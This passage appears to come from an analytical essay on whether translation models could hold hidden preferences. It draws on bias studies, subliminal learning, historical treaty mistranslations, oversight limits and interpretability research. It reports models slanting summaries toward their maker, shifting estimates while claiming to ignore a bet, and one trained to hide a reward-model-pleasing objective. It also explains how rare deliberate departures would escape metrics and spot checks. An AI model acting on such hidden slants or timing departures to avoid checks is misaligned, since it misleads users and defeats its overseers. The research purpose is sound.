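*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation systems and language models on Basque and found that their translations reflected real gender differences between occupations only to a limited extent, and systematically exaggerated the masculine. Sensible guessing, based on men holding most of the jobs in some professions, therefore explains only a little of the lean toward masculine forms. The paper attributes the excess to the training data, where masculine forms are more frequent and are also used when gender is unknown or mixed.

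### Formality and politically loaded terms

A translator putting English "you" into German must choose between the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle cite a 2022 study by Měchura of cases like this, where the source text leaves gender, number or formality unspecified. Translation systems chose either at random or with a statistical bias. A bias towards *du* is about as easy to count as one towards masculine nouns.

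Political wording is harder to assess. An English translator who meets *Malvinas* in a Spanish text can write "the Falklands" or "the Malvinas". Both names refer to the same islands, but each suggests a view about who owns them. A system that always wrote "the Falklands" might favour Britain, or it might just use the normal English name. To tell which, an investigator would have to have several systems translate the same texts in both directions, and include disputes in which the normal English term favours the other side.

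An experiment on career advice in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this problem, although the models weren't translating. A user was weighing an interesting job against a better-paid but duller one at another company, and asked only for relevant research papers with a two-sentence summary of each. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic makes, cited a paper on how employees reshape their own jobs in 50 percent of responses when the dull job was at Anthropic, and in 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

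The summaries of that paper changed too. On a scale from 0 (argues for staying) to 100 (argues for leaving), a judge model gave them an average of 60 when the offer came from Anthropic and 53 when the user already worked there. Summarizing leaves a model much more freedom than translating does, but the source also fixes the content, and here the slant differed even though the source was the same. The OpenAI models showed no bias of this kind, and Google's Gemini showed a slight one against its own company.

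### Habit or preference

A consistent tilt shows that something favours one output. A preference, in the functional sense, favours an outcome, and many tilts have simpler explanations.

Greedy decoding can turn a small majority in the training data into a uniform choice, as with the doctor who was always "he". Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the sampled translation most similar to the others, can have a similar effect. If 70 of 100 samples make the doctor a man, it will usually pick a masculine one. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (Jon and Bojar, 2026) cites evidence that this method can reinforce a bias towards frequent words. It also reviews several studies in which machine translations used a less varied vocabulary than human ones, though a study of news articles found no such gap.

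A translation system that favours frequent words can appear to have a motive. If harsh words for a faulty product are rarer than mild ones, the system will soften criticism of every manufacturer. Someone who read only its translations about one company might conclude that it was protecting that company.

One way to investigate a tilt is to add context that settles the choice, as the WinoMT pairs do. If the tilt disappears, the model was filling in missing information; if it persists, the model is failing to use the context or overriding it. The test is better at measuring a tilt's strength than at identifying its cause, because a strong habit can override a pronoun, while a model with a hidden objective might tilt only where nobody could call the result a mistake.

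Varying the stakes while keeping the wording fixed is more informative, because a habit of choosing frequent words shouldn't depend on who benefits. An investigator could have a model translate the same report of a battery fire many times, changing only what the instructions say will follow from a severe or a mild version. Betley and colleagues used this design with numerical estimates. They asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In a second prompt they swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unaffected model should land on the good side about half the time. If p is the share of estimates that do, then

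bias = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, meaning their answers fell on the good side about 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58 percent. Word frequencies can't easily explain this, because the two prompts contain the same words with "good" and "bad" exchanged. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they reached the good side, while writing in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because most of the tasks were developed on Claude and a low score may only reflect a weaker preference about the outcome.

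In another of their tests, models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, picked one of two activities "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. With a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. With a coin-flip tool, it fell to 0.14, because heads conventionally means the first option, which left little to interpret. The expression claim predicts this pattern, since the ratings presumably stayed the same but the model had less room to act on them. Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out that the models were choosing what they thought would be best for the friends. That would still be a preference under the functional definition, though a more benign one.

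An investigator can also look for the same tilt in unrelated tasks. If it comes from a preference for one company rather than a habit tied to certain words, it should appear in summaries, grades and advice as well as translations. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. They found stable leanings, such as an aversion to tedious work, that were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. Training objectives didn't explain many of these leanings.

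Some evidence points to an internal state behind such choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes fitting a linear formula that predicts task choices from the internal activations of two open-weight models. Adding the corresponding vector to the activations at a task's tokens strongly affected which task the model completed. This is closer to the functional definition than a count of outputs, because it identifies an internal state that changes the model's choices when altered.

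### Stated preferences and assigned tasks

If models have preferences, they may still not act on them when given a task. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models which recipients a user should give to. The two rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

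The models also answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, with correct answers earning money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. More complex tasks showed no effect, though the experiment was too small to detect a slight one.

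This fits the entropy argument well, because advice about donations has no single right answer, while a question about a passage usually does. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. When asked for advice, the models were told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. Slama and colleagues also suggest that training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences when a task helps a user.

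Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, included translation among the tasks they gave seven models. They first had the models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, to work out how each model ranked them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated from Chinese into English. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judge models compared pairs of entries without knowing what had been promised.

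| Comparison, and whose wins the figures count | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred against dispreferred outcome: preferred | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Plea for effort against none: plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer: "world-class" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against none: harmful | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

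A preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the tasks. For translation, the 95 percent confidence interval was 43.1 to 52.8 percent. The models could translate better or worse, since a plea for effort improved their translations and a harmful outcome lowered the quality (interval 41.1 to 47.7 percent). The plea improved translations much less than the other kinds of writing, possibly because the source leaves less room for improvement or because the judges found good translations harder to tell apart.

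However, a preference could affect more than a translation's quality. A model that favours one country might translate a speech as well as it otherwise would, but still choose kinder words for that country. Zhou and Ackerman's results count against the idea that models try harder for outcomes they prefer, but don't show whether a model's preferences bias its wording.

Asking models directly is a poor substitute for such a test. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' answers about their own behaviour predicted it with a score of 0.24, while the answers other models gave about themselves predicted the same behaviour better, with a score of 0.35. The answers seem to reflect a general picture of how AI models behave and to contain very little that is specific to the model giving them.

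### Subliminal learning

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by installing a preference on purpose. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait from another through data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it continue lists of random numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student names the owl more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. This works only if both models start from the same base model.

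Amjith and colleagues also summarise a follow-up by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the effect to a small set of "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. When Schrodi and colleagues excluded these positions from the student's training, the trait mostly failed to transfer. The teachers' predicted tokens differ only at these positions by definition, but the experiment showed that so few positions carried most of what the student learned.

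A simple calculation shows why such positions should be rare and why they should occur where the next token is open. Suppose a trait adds 0.1 to a model's raw score for one token. To overtake a rival, the token has to make up a gap equal to the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

- At 51 to 49 percent, the gap is ln(51/49), or about 0.04, so the trait changes the model's first choice.
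- At 99 to 1 percent, the gap is ln(99), or about 4.6, so the first choice stays the same.

A weak preference changes the most likely token only where two options are nearly tied, but a few such places may be enough to pass the preference on to another model. Extending this from lists of random numbers to translation is an inference, because a translation leaves far less open. But translations also have near-ties, such as "faulty" and "imperfect", and a translation service produces a great deal of text. A reader may also be unable to see how a word choice is connected to the preference. According to Amjith and colleagues, Zur and colleagues found that raising the probability of "owl" in one model also raised the probability of the number 087.

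The student acquires a fairly specific preference. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), when asked about preferences, students trained by a teacher of the same model gave the teacher's animal a probability 0.05 to 0.61 higher than comparison models did. No other animal gained more than 0.017. The increase was a small fraction of this on prompts unrelated to animals, so a search for the preference in unrelated tasks could easily miss it, even if it had been deliberately trained. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits often rise as well, but it measures gains in the logarithm of the probability. A trait that goes from 0.1 to 1 percent becomes ten times as likely while gaining less than 0.01 in probability, so the two results may be compatible.

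It is less clear that the student acquires a preference at all. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher told either to love cats or to hate them. The original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8 percent of its answers. Students of the cat-loving teacher did so in 42 percent, and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39 percent. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, though the third did in 60 percent of its answers. This suggests that the cat students had mostly learned to mention cats rather than to like or dislike them. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 percent of answers if their teacher loved it and 3 percent if their teacher hated it.

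## Small choices with large consequences

Low entropy may leave a preference little room to affect a translation, but even a small change in wording could have large consequences. Choosing between two equally likely words takes one bit whether the words appear in a recipe or a treaty. In some well-documented cases, people have blamed the translation of a treaty or wartime statement for serious harm, although historians disagree about how much the wording mattered.

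A model is permitted to choose between translations that competent judges would accept. Those judges would reject a mistranslation, so it can mislead readers only if none of them compares it with the source in time.

### The Treaty of Waitangi

On 4 February 1840, Captain William Hobson, whom Britain had sent to New Zealand to acquire sovereignty, gave the missionary Henry Williams the English text of a treaty with the Māori chiefs. Williams translated it overnight with the help of his 21-year-old son, according to Te Papa, New Zealand's national museum.

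In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty", but in the Māori text they give the Queen *te kawanatanga katoa*. The Waitangi Tribunal's *He Whakaputanga me te Tiriti The Declaration and the Treaty* (2014) explains that *kawanatanga* joins *kawana*, from the English "governor", to an ending that forms abstract nouns. The chiefs knew the governors of New South Wales as *kawana*, and the Māori New Testament gave Pontius Pilate the same title. The second article of the Māori text guarantees the chiefs *te tino rangatiratanga*, their full chiefly authority, while the English text guarantees only possession of their lands and other property.

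The Waitangi Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty* points out that Williams had no exact equivalent for "sovereignty". He did have alternatives, though. The Spinoff's *On this day in 1835* notes that the Māori text of an earlier declaration of independence used *kīngitanga* (kingship) and *mana* (authority) for "all sovereign power and authority". If Williams could have written *kawanatanga*, *kīngitanga*, *mana*, or *kīngitanga* and *mana* together, his choice carried at most 2 bits. Spread over a Māori text of fewer than 400 words, that is roughly 0.005 bits per word.

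The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that the chiefs who signed that month did not cede sovereignty. It based this on more than the choice of one word. Hobson and his agents told the chiefs that the governor would control British subjects and protect Māori, and the chiefs asked for assurances that he would be their equal. NZHistory, a government history site, suggests that the spoken explanations may have mattered more than the differences between the texts.

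Wyatt (2026) defends the translation in *One Faith, One Love, One Law*. She argues that Britain wanted an overriding authority to govern and make laws, without ownership of the land, and that *kawanatanga* conveyed this. She rejects the historian Ruth Ross's claim that Williams left out *mana* deliberately. So people who know both languages well still disagree about whether Williams mistranslated or made a permitted choice, and about whether he was acting on a wish to get the treaty signed. The text alone can't settle the second question.

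### Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale

In 1889, Italy and Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia signed a treaty in Italian and Amharic. Under Article 17 of the Amharic version, "it shall be possible for him to communicate" with the kings of Europe with Italy's assistance. In the Italian version, he "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all such dealings. Italy claimed that the Italian wording made Ethiopia its protectorate.

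The source gave the translator no real choice here. No competent judge would accept an option to use Italy's services and an obligation to use them as translations of each other. The translation's low entropy didn't protect Menelik, because nobody compared the two versions effectively before he signed. The Italian text even included a clause declaring that the versions agreed perfectly and had equal authority.

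Menelik kept writing to European rulers himself. In March 1890 the German emperor replied that the Italian government would give Menelik's wishes sympathetic consideration, and by August Menelik had discovered the discrepancy. He refused Italy's protection, and diplomacy failed. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence after losing to it at Adwa in 1896.

*The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964) blames the mistranslation on the Italian negotiator, Pietro Antonelli, who had worded the Italian draft and knew some Amharic. Several Italian writers had blamed Menelik or his interpreter. A sequel, *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966), argues that the Italian version of the article was void and that the protectorate never existed, but leaves open whether Antonelli intended the confusion. The mistranslation wasn't the only cause of the war.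 Even after the discrepancy came to light, Italy would not settle the border unless Menelik accepted its version.

### The Japanese reply of July 1945

In late July 1945, the Allies called on Japan to surrender unconditionally. At a press conference on 28 July, Prime Minister Suzuki reportedly answered that his government would *mokusatsu* the demand. The US State Department's *Press Conference Statement by Prime Minister Suzuki* shows that American monitors translated this as "ignore it entirely". In 1950 Kazuo Kawai, who taught history at Stanford, argued that Suzuki had meant to withhold comment, and that a correct translation would have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima.

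Naimushin (2021), in *Hiroshima, Mokusatsu and Alleged Mistranslations*, calls this a myth. The 1918 and 1931 editions of a standard dictionary defined *mokusatsu* as "take no notice of, ignore" and "treat with silent contempt". The milder "remain in a wise and masterly inactivity" first appeared in the 1954 edition. More importantly, Suzuki also said that the government saw no important value in the demand and would "resolutely fight" on. His answer would still have been a refusal if the translation had said "withhold comment" instead of "ignore". Naimushin also cites the scholar Torikai's view that President Truman would have dropped the bomb whichever word Suzuki had used.

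However, a translator for Japan's Domei news agency who attended the press conference remembered Suzuki saying "No comment". If he was right, the trouble began in the Japanese reports, before anyone translated them.

This case supports the expression claim, since the surrounding sentences fixed the message and a different word would probably have changed nothing. The three cases show that one word can matter a great deal, but not how often it does, because people seldom study a translation this closely unless something has gone wrong.

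### How an average hides one departure

One altered sentence in a large translation service hardly changes the average loss, just as one badly predicted word in a million tokens hardly does. Suppose a model translates a million sentences faithfully except one, in which it changes a dose. If it gave the right dose a probability of about one in a million, the extra loss of 20 bits would raise the average by only 0.00002 bits per sentence. If a quality metric scored each faithful translation 90 out of 100 and the altered one 0, the average would fall from 90 to 89.99991.

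The entropy of the model's output changes just as little. If the model departs from the source at random, with a probability ε of one in a million for each sentence, the uncertainty about whether it will do so adds

−ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε) ≈ 0.00002 bits per sentence

If something in the source always triggers the departure, this uncertainty disappears, because the source then determines when the model departs from it.

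A developer couldn't find such a departure by measuring the average loss more carefully. If the losses on individual sentences have a standard deviation of 30 bits, an average over a million sentences has a standard error of 0.03 bits, which is 1,500 times the altered dose's effect on the average. Even if the developer knew that the model was within 0.01 bits per sentence of the best achievable loss, the model could still have 10,000 bits of excess training loss over a million sentences, enough for 500 such changes at 20 bits each.

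The rate of departures doesn't show how much harm they do, either. Suppose ten of the million sentences have very serious consequences. A random error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of affecting one of them, but a model acting on a preference could wait for one. The average loss would be about the same in both cases. But the model would have to recognise the opportunity from the text alone, which is harder than favouring the same word every time.

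The auditor needed 344 examples to detect a consistent bias, but a single wrong dose would provide no series of choices to count. Comparing that sentence with the source would reveal the error, but someone would have to check it.

### Readers who can't check

People who can't read the source may accept any fluent translation that fits what they already know. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) describes a study of how people use imperfect machine translations in everyday situations. Users who didn't know both languages relied on the translations too much, even though they weren't especially confident in them, because they couldn't evaluate them and didn't know what else to do. Experiencing the effects of errors during the study made them reconsider that reliance.

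Readers can still catch many errors without seeing the source. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that a person could identify 325 of 333 errors (97.6 percent) from the translation alone. The figure covers only errors that evaluators noticed and reported. The source was needed to identify 6 of the 149 major errors and 2 of the 184 minor ones. These were also ordinary mistakes, which may read oddly or contradict the text around them, but a model that altered a dose to suit a preference could make the new number plausible.

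Swapped names are an example of an error that reads well. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that none of the metrics it tested detected when one named entity, such as a person or place, replaced another. It also tested simple rules for finding name errors, using the source, the target and the part of the translation already marked as wrong. The best rule was right in 64 percent of the cases it flagged and the worst in 15 percent, and results varied greatly between language pairs.

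Automatic metrics often miss small changes with large effects on meaning. When only the key word of a sentence was wrong, the evaluators in *Omnilingual MT* (2026) gave the translation a low score, but the metrics scored it much higher than expected because almost everything else was correct. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every metric scored a reasonable translation above an unrelated or scrambled one, but the metrics were poor at detecting wrong tenses, substituted titles and old words translated in their modern sense. No metric was reliable for every type of error.

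Some software looks for critical errors, meaning changes with consequences for health, safety, law or money. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), the best system in a 2021 competition scored only 0.55 for English to German on Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is no better than chance. In a separate test, a strong quality estimator missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) concludes that people still need to oversee translations where such errors matter.

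Newer language models may be better at checking translations, and they seem to make few errors of this kind themselves. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Terra to judge whether translations kept the source's negation, because researchers widely report that standard metrics misjudge this. The models it tested mostly kept the negation, though slightly less often than they kept positive sentences positive. Using a language model as the judge helps only if it doesn't tend to overlook the same errors.

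### Two languages and no bilingual speakers

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case in which nobody can check a model's translations. There is plenty of text in English and in an alien language, Klingon, but there are no translations between them and no speakers of both. A model trained on all this text becomes fluent in each language. In some sense it has learned what many Klingon sentences mean in English, but its developers have no clear way to train it to tell them.

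People training a model to translate Klingon can't compute a cross-entropy loss for its translations without reference translations. They can't reward good answers either, because a rater who doesn't know Klingon can't choose between two English explanations of a Klingon sentence. Having two models argue before a human judge doesn't obviously help. If one claims that *qapla* means "great success" and the other claims it means "minor success", the evidence may consist of slight clues spread over a huge number of phrases.

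Christiano knew of existing methods for learning translation without paired texts, but he didn't find them fully satisfactory. His own idea was to train a helper model whose explanations would let a person predict the next word of a Klingon text. Good predictions would suggest good explanations. However, a wrong explanation might also lead to the right prediction, so the method would depend on sound assumptions about which helpers were plausible to begin with. He called the idea a vague hope and not yet a concrete proposal.

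Premise 1 could still be true in this case, because a Klingon sentence might have a nearly fixed meaning in English. Premise 2 fails, because nobody can notice or penalise a wrong translation. Translating a sentence into English and back wouldn't reveal the error, since a model that swapped "great" and "minor" in both directions would return the original Klingon every time.

Real languages rarely present the problem in such a pure form, but some come close. *Omnilingual MT* covers 1,600 languages, which form about 1.28 million pairs. For most pairs, it may be hard to find anyone who reads both languages well.

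### What checking can achieve

When people know a text is important, they can have someone else review the translation. On the morning of 5 February 1840, Hobson and Williams went over the Māori text with James Busby, who had been Britain's official representative in New Zealand. The Waitangi Tribunal reports that they changed only the word for the confederation of chiefs, because Busby wanted it to match the 1835 declaration. They kept the word *kawanatanga*. A reviewer who wants the same outcome as the translator may not object to the word that matters most.

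Back-translation, in which a second person translates the translation back into the source language without consulting the original, would have drawn attention to that word. The Tribunal compared six modern English translations of the Māori text. In the first article, all six use "government", "governance", "governorship" or "Governor", and never "sovereignty". Back-translation can also introduce differences. In the third article, two of the six give Māori the duties of British subjects as well as their rights, while the other four mention no duties. Someone who knows both languages still has to decide whether each difference comes from the translation or the back-translation.

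Random spot checks are likely to miss rare departures. If one dose has been altered somewhere in the million sentences, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of including it. But if only 1,000 of the sentences contain doses, a checker can read all of them, including the altered one, with a tenth of the work. Targeted checks could greatly narrow the tolerance in the sentences where mistakes would do the most harm, provided someone can identify those sentences beforehand.

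The benefit of a second checker depends on how different it is from the first. If each checker misses 20 percent of altered sentences and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If they miss the same sentences, 20 percent get past both. A second copy of the translation model would therefore be a poor checker.

A translation also rarely decides an outcome by itself. A pharmacist may question an unusual dose, and parties to an agreement usually talk and write to each other, so they have other chances to discover a misunderstanding. Menelik discovered his misunderstanding this way, but Italy had already notified thirteen governments of its claim.

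## Whether a goal can exist without affecting the output

The main reply to the entropy argument is that a translation model could have a goal and never show it, even if checking were so thorough that the model could deliver only one text for each source. This reply depends on what a preference is, and it fails if having a preference just means behaving in certain ways.

### Pain that nobody shows

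The reply has to deny logical behaviourism, which Putnam (1965) describes in *Brains and Behavior*. Around 1930, the logical behaviourists held that all talk about mental events could be translated into talk about actual or potential behaviour. On their view, "the model favours the manufacturer" would be shorthand for a long list of statements about what the model writes or would write. Later behaviourists gave up on exact translations and claimed only that the meanings of mental words guarantee some link with behaviour, for example that people in pain normally say "ouch".

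Putnam compares pain to a disease. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms, but once they knew that a virus caused it, they decided that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. The word had referred to whatever normally caused the symptoms, and a statement about a cause can't be translated into statements about its effects. Putnam argues that pain is likewise what normally causes wincing and screaming, and that there could therefore be a world in which it causes neither.

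To show this, Putnam imagines "super-spartans", who have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but they think it important not to show it. If asked, they will admit to agony in a pleasant, even voice. He then imagines people in an "X-world" who also suppress all talk of pain. They pretend not to know the word "pain", although each may privately find it unbearable. If this story is consistent, the fact that someone is in pain doesn't entail anything about how they behave, or even how they normally behave. Pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and ideals.

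A behaviourist could object that nobody could ever test whether the X-worlders felt pain. Putnam answers that their behaviour isn't the only evidence. Suppose scientists discovered "V-waves" coming from human brains and found a simple way to decode them into unspoken thoughts. If the same method turned the X-worlders' waves into coherent English complaints about pain, chance would be a very poor explanation. Further evidence could still overturn the conclusion, such as a second set of waves that Putnam imagines decoding into the X-worlders' laughter at having fooled everyone with the first.

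A model that favoured the manufacturer but gave accuracy priority could resemble a super-spartan. Whenever only one translation was accurate, it would write the same text as a model that didn't care about the manufacturer. Putnam adds in a note that knowing a creature prefers A to B doesn't tell us how it will behave unless we also know its other preferences and beliefs.

But super-spartans would still show pain if their other attitudes changed. Putnam describes one who gives up the ideology and begins to show pain like anyone else. His story separates mental states from actual behaviour, but not from dispositions to behave.

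### Creatures that can't act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson tries to describe wanting without even a disposition to act. He imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology for any behaviour and aren't disposed to behave. If a Weather Watcher can want rain, wanting something can't consist in a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against that theory of wanting, but he finds little argument for Strawson's own proposal, which ties wanting closely to pleasant and unpleasant experience.

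The Weather Watchers are persuasive largely because we imagine them having experiences, such as disappointment when the sky stays clear. Anyone who uses them to argue that a translation model could have a goal that doesn't affect its output must either assume that the model has experiences too or give another reason to think it could have such a goal. The functional definition of a preference doesn't require assuming that the model has experiences.

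Functionalists define mental states by their causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states of the system, as Protevi (2016) explains in notes on Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States*. By this definition, a state that cannot affect anything is not a preference. For example, a translation model might store a number that no later computation reads. We could label that number "favours the manufacturer" or "favours the manufacturer's rival", but nothing about it would make either label correct.

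This answer doesn't require a state to affect the output, because it may affect other internal states instead. Owens (2014) defends a related account in which describing someone's mind means describing their dispositions to behave, feel and think. On such an account, a Weather Watcher's state could count as a desire for rain if it disposed the creature to keep thinking about clouds.

On a middle position, a preference requires only a disposition to act if circumstances allowed. Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires* that this requirement can easily become empty. If the triggering conditions are broad enough, everyone with a desire meets it, because they would bring about what they want if they could. A Weather Watcher, for example, would perhaps seek out rain if it had legs. Milligan therefore argues for narrower conditions.

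We can reasonably limit the hypothetical cases to those where the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed and only the inputs or decoding method change. If the model would favour the manufacturer in a sentence that allowed two wordings, it already has that disposition. But if it would do so only after further training, that isn't evidence of its present preferences, because developers could train almost any model to favour almost anyone.

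| View | What a preference requires | Could a model limited to one text have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviourism | Behaviour that shows it | No |
| Functionalism | A possible effect on other states or on outputs | Yes, if it could make a difference somewhere |
| Middle position | A disposition to act if circumstances allowed | Yes, if another input would bring it out |
| Strawson's view | Wanting or liking something, with no disposition to act | Yes, if the model can want or like things |

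The working definition of a preference implies the middle position and also requires an internal cause. A preference has to be a stable internal state, so a list of actual and possible outputs isn't enough. It also has to be able to steer choices when there is an opportunity, which excludes the Weather Watchers' desires and the unread number. For the model that puts accuracy first, an opportunity is a choice between equally accurate texts that treat the manufacturer differently, which requires output slack.

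A preference as weak as the trait in the subliminal learning calculation could be a state of this kind. It would be present in every sentence but would change the model's first choice of word only where two words were almost equally likely.

### What a copied sentence doesn't show

The philosophical cases show that a preference can, in principle, exist without affecting the output. Two sets of experiments by Anthropic test the narrower question of whether a model can represent a subject internally while writing an unrelated text.

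Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a given sentence and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", as they wrote. In a second version of the prompt, he told them not to think about the word. He compared the model's internal activations at each token of the sentence with a vector representing the word, using cosine similarity:

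cos(a, v) = (a · v) / (|a| |v|)

Here, a is the list of activations and v is the word's vector. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Lindsey used the vectors of unrelated words as a baseline.

All the models represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it. They represented it less strongly when told not to, though in most models it was still above the baseline. The signal tended to jump at particular tokens, with no obvious pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked much like a direct instruction. Lindsey also tried control prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", and the difference between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or absent. The effect therefore doesn't come simply from placing the word in a positive or negative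 phrase.

In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the signal fell to the baseline by the last layer, just before the model chooses a token. Lindsey concludes that it had effectively no influence on the output. In the older Claude 3 models it was still above the baseline there, which suggests that it made them slightly more likely to say the word. He warns that the models' control over these states is highly imperfect. The representation may also be a by-product of preparing to write about the word, even though the prompt told the model to write nothing else.

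Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read the internal states in a different way. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state tends to make the model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change in the activations h at one token changes the final layer's activations at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

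J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a state by J_ℓ estimates its average effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns this estimate into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. Because the estimate is an average, a word can rank highly even if the model isn't about to output it.

Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. In both cases, the last layers switched to the next piece of the word "crookedly". The copied sentence contained no trace of the fruit or the calculation.

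Over many trials, the lens showed the target concept in a substantial share of cases when Gurnee and colleagues told the model to think about it, and almost never when they gave no instruction. The concept still appeared when they told the model to ignore it, though less often than when they told it to think about it. But mentioning the concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it, so some of what the lens shows may only reflect what the prompt mentioned.

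In a related test, Gurnee and colleagues told a model that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report anything it noticed. They then added the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the prompt. The model didn't start writing about lightning, but it named lightning when it came to say what the thought was. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the planted one in most trials. The vector had little effect on the surrounding text but a strong effect where the question made it relevant, much as the middle position requires of a preference.

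The lens does part of what Putnam's V-wave decoder does, but its output is much less informative. It gives a ranked list of single tokens without showing how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without any sign of how the model relates them. We couldn't tell from a list containing "manufacturer" and "success" whether the model wanted the manufacturer to succeed, expected it to, or was reading a sentence about its success.

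### From a concept to a goal

A model can represent aquariums without having a goal that involves them. A goal would have to favour one outcome over another, last beyond a single instruction and affect what the model did when it had a choice. The copying experiments didn't test for any of these properties. The experimenters also told the models what to hold in mind, so at most the models were silently carrying out a second assigned task.

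Other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues avoid some of these limits. In one, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the beginning of its answer to commit it to the option it had rejected. Right after the forced choice, the lens showed a strong "BUT". The "BUT" was much weaker when they forced the option the model preferred, a false statement, or an option that clearly didn't fit the views of a person in the question.

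The model rarely voiced the objection. In 88 percent of cases it went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11 percent it stopped. When the forced answer was false or didn't fit the person described, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped. This resembles the super-spartans more than the aquarium test does, because nobody had told the model to object. However, the "BUT" may only reflect a difference between the forced answer and the one the model would have given. Gurnee and colleagues didn't show that it comes from a state that favours animal welfare.

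Another experiment used a model with a known hidden objective. Marks and colleagues had trained it to believe that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to cater to these supposed biases and hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues read this model's internal states at the start of its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the objective.

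The multiplication has only one correct answer, 391, and the hidden objective gives no reason to change it. A banana bread recipe can be written in many ways, and there the model tends to add chocolate. The same weights therefore produce an ordinary answer to one prompt and a slanted answer to the other, while the lens shows signs of the objective in both. This experiment supports the reply better than the others do, but it doesn't show that "reward" and "bias" are the goal itself. Those words could be active because the model was trained on a lot of text about biased reward models and the subject is familiar. Gurnee and colleagues also knew which words to look for.

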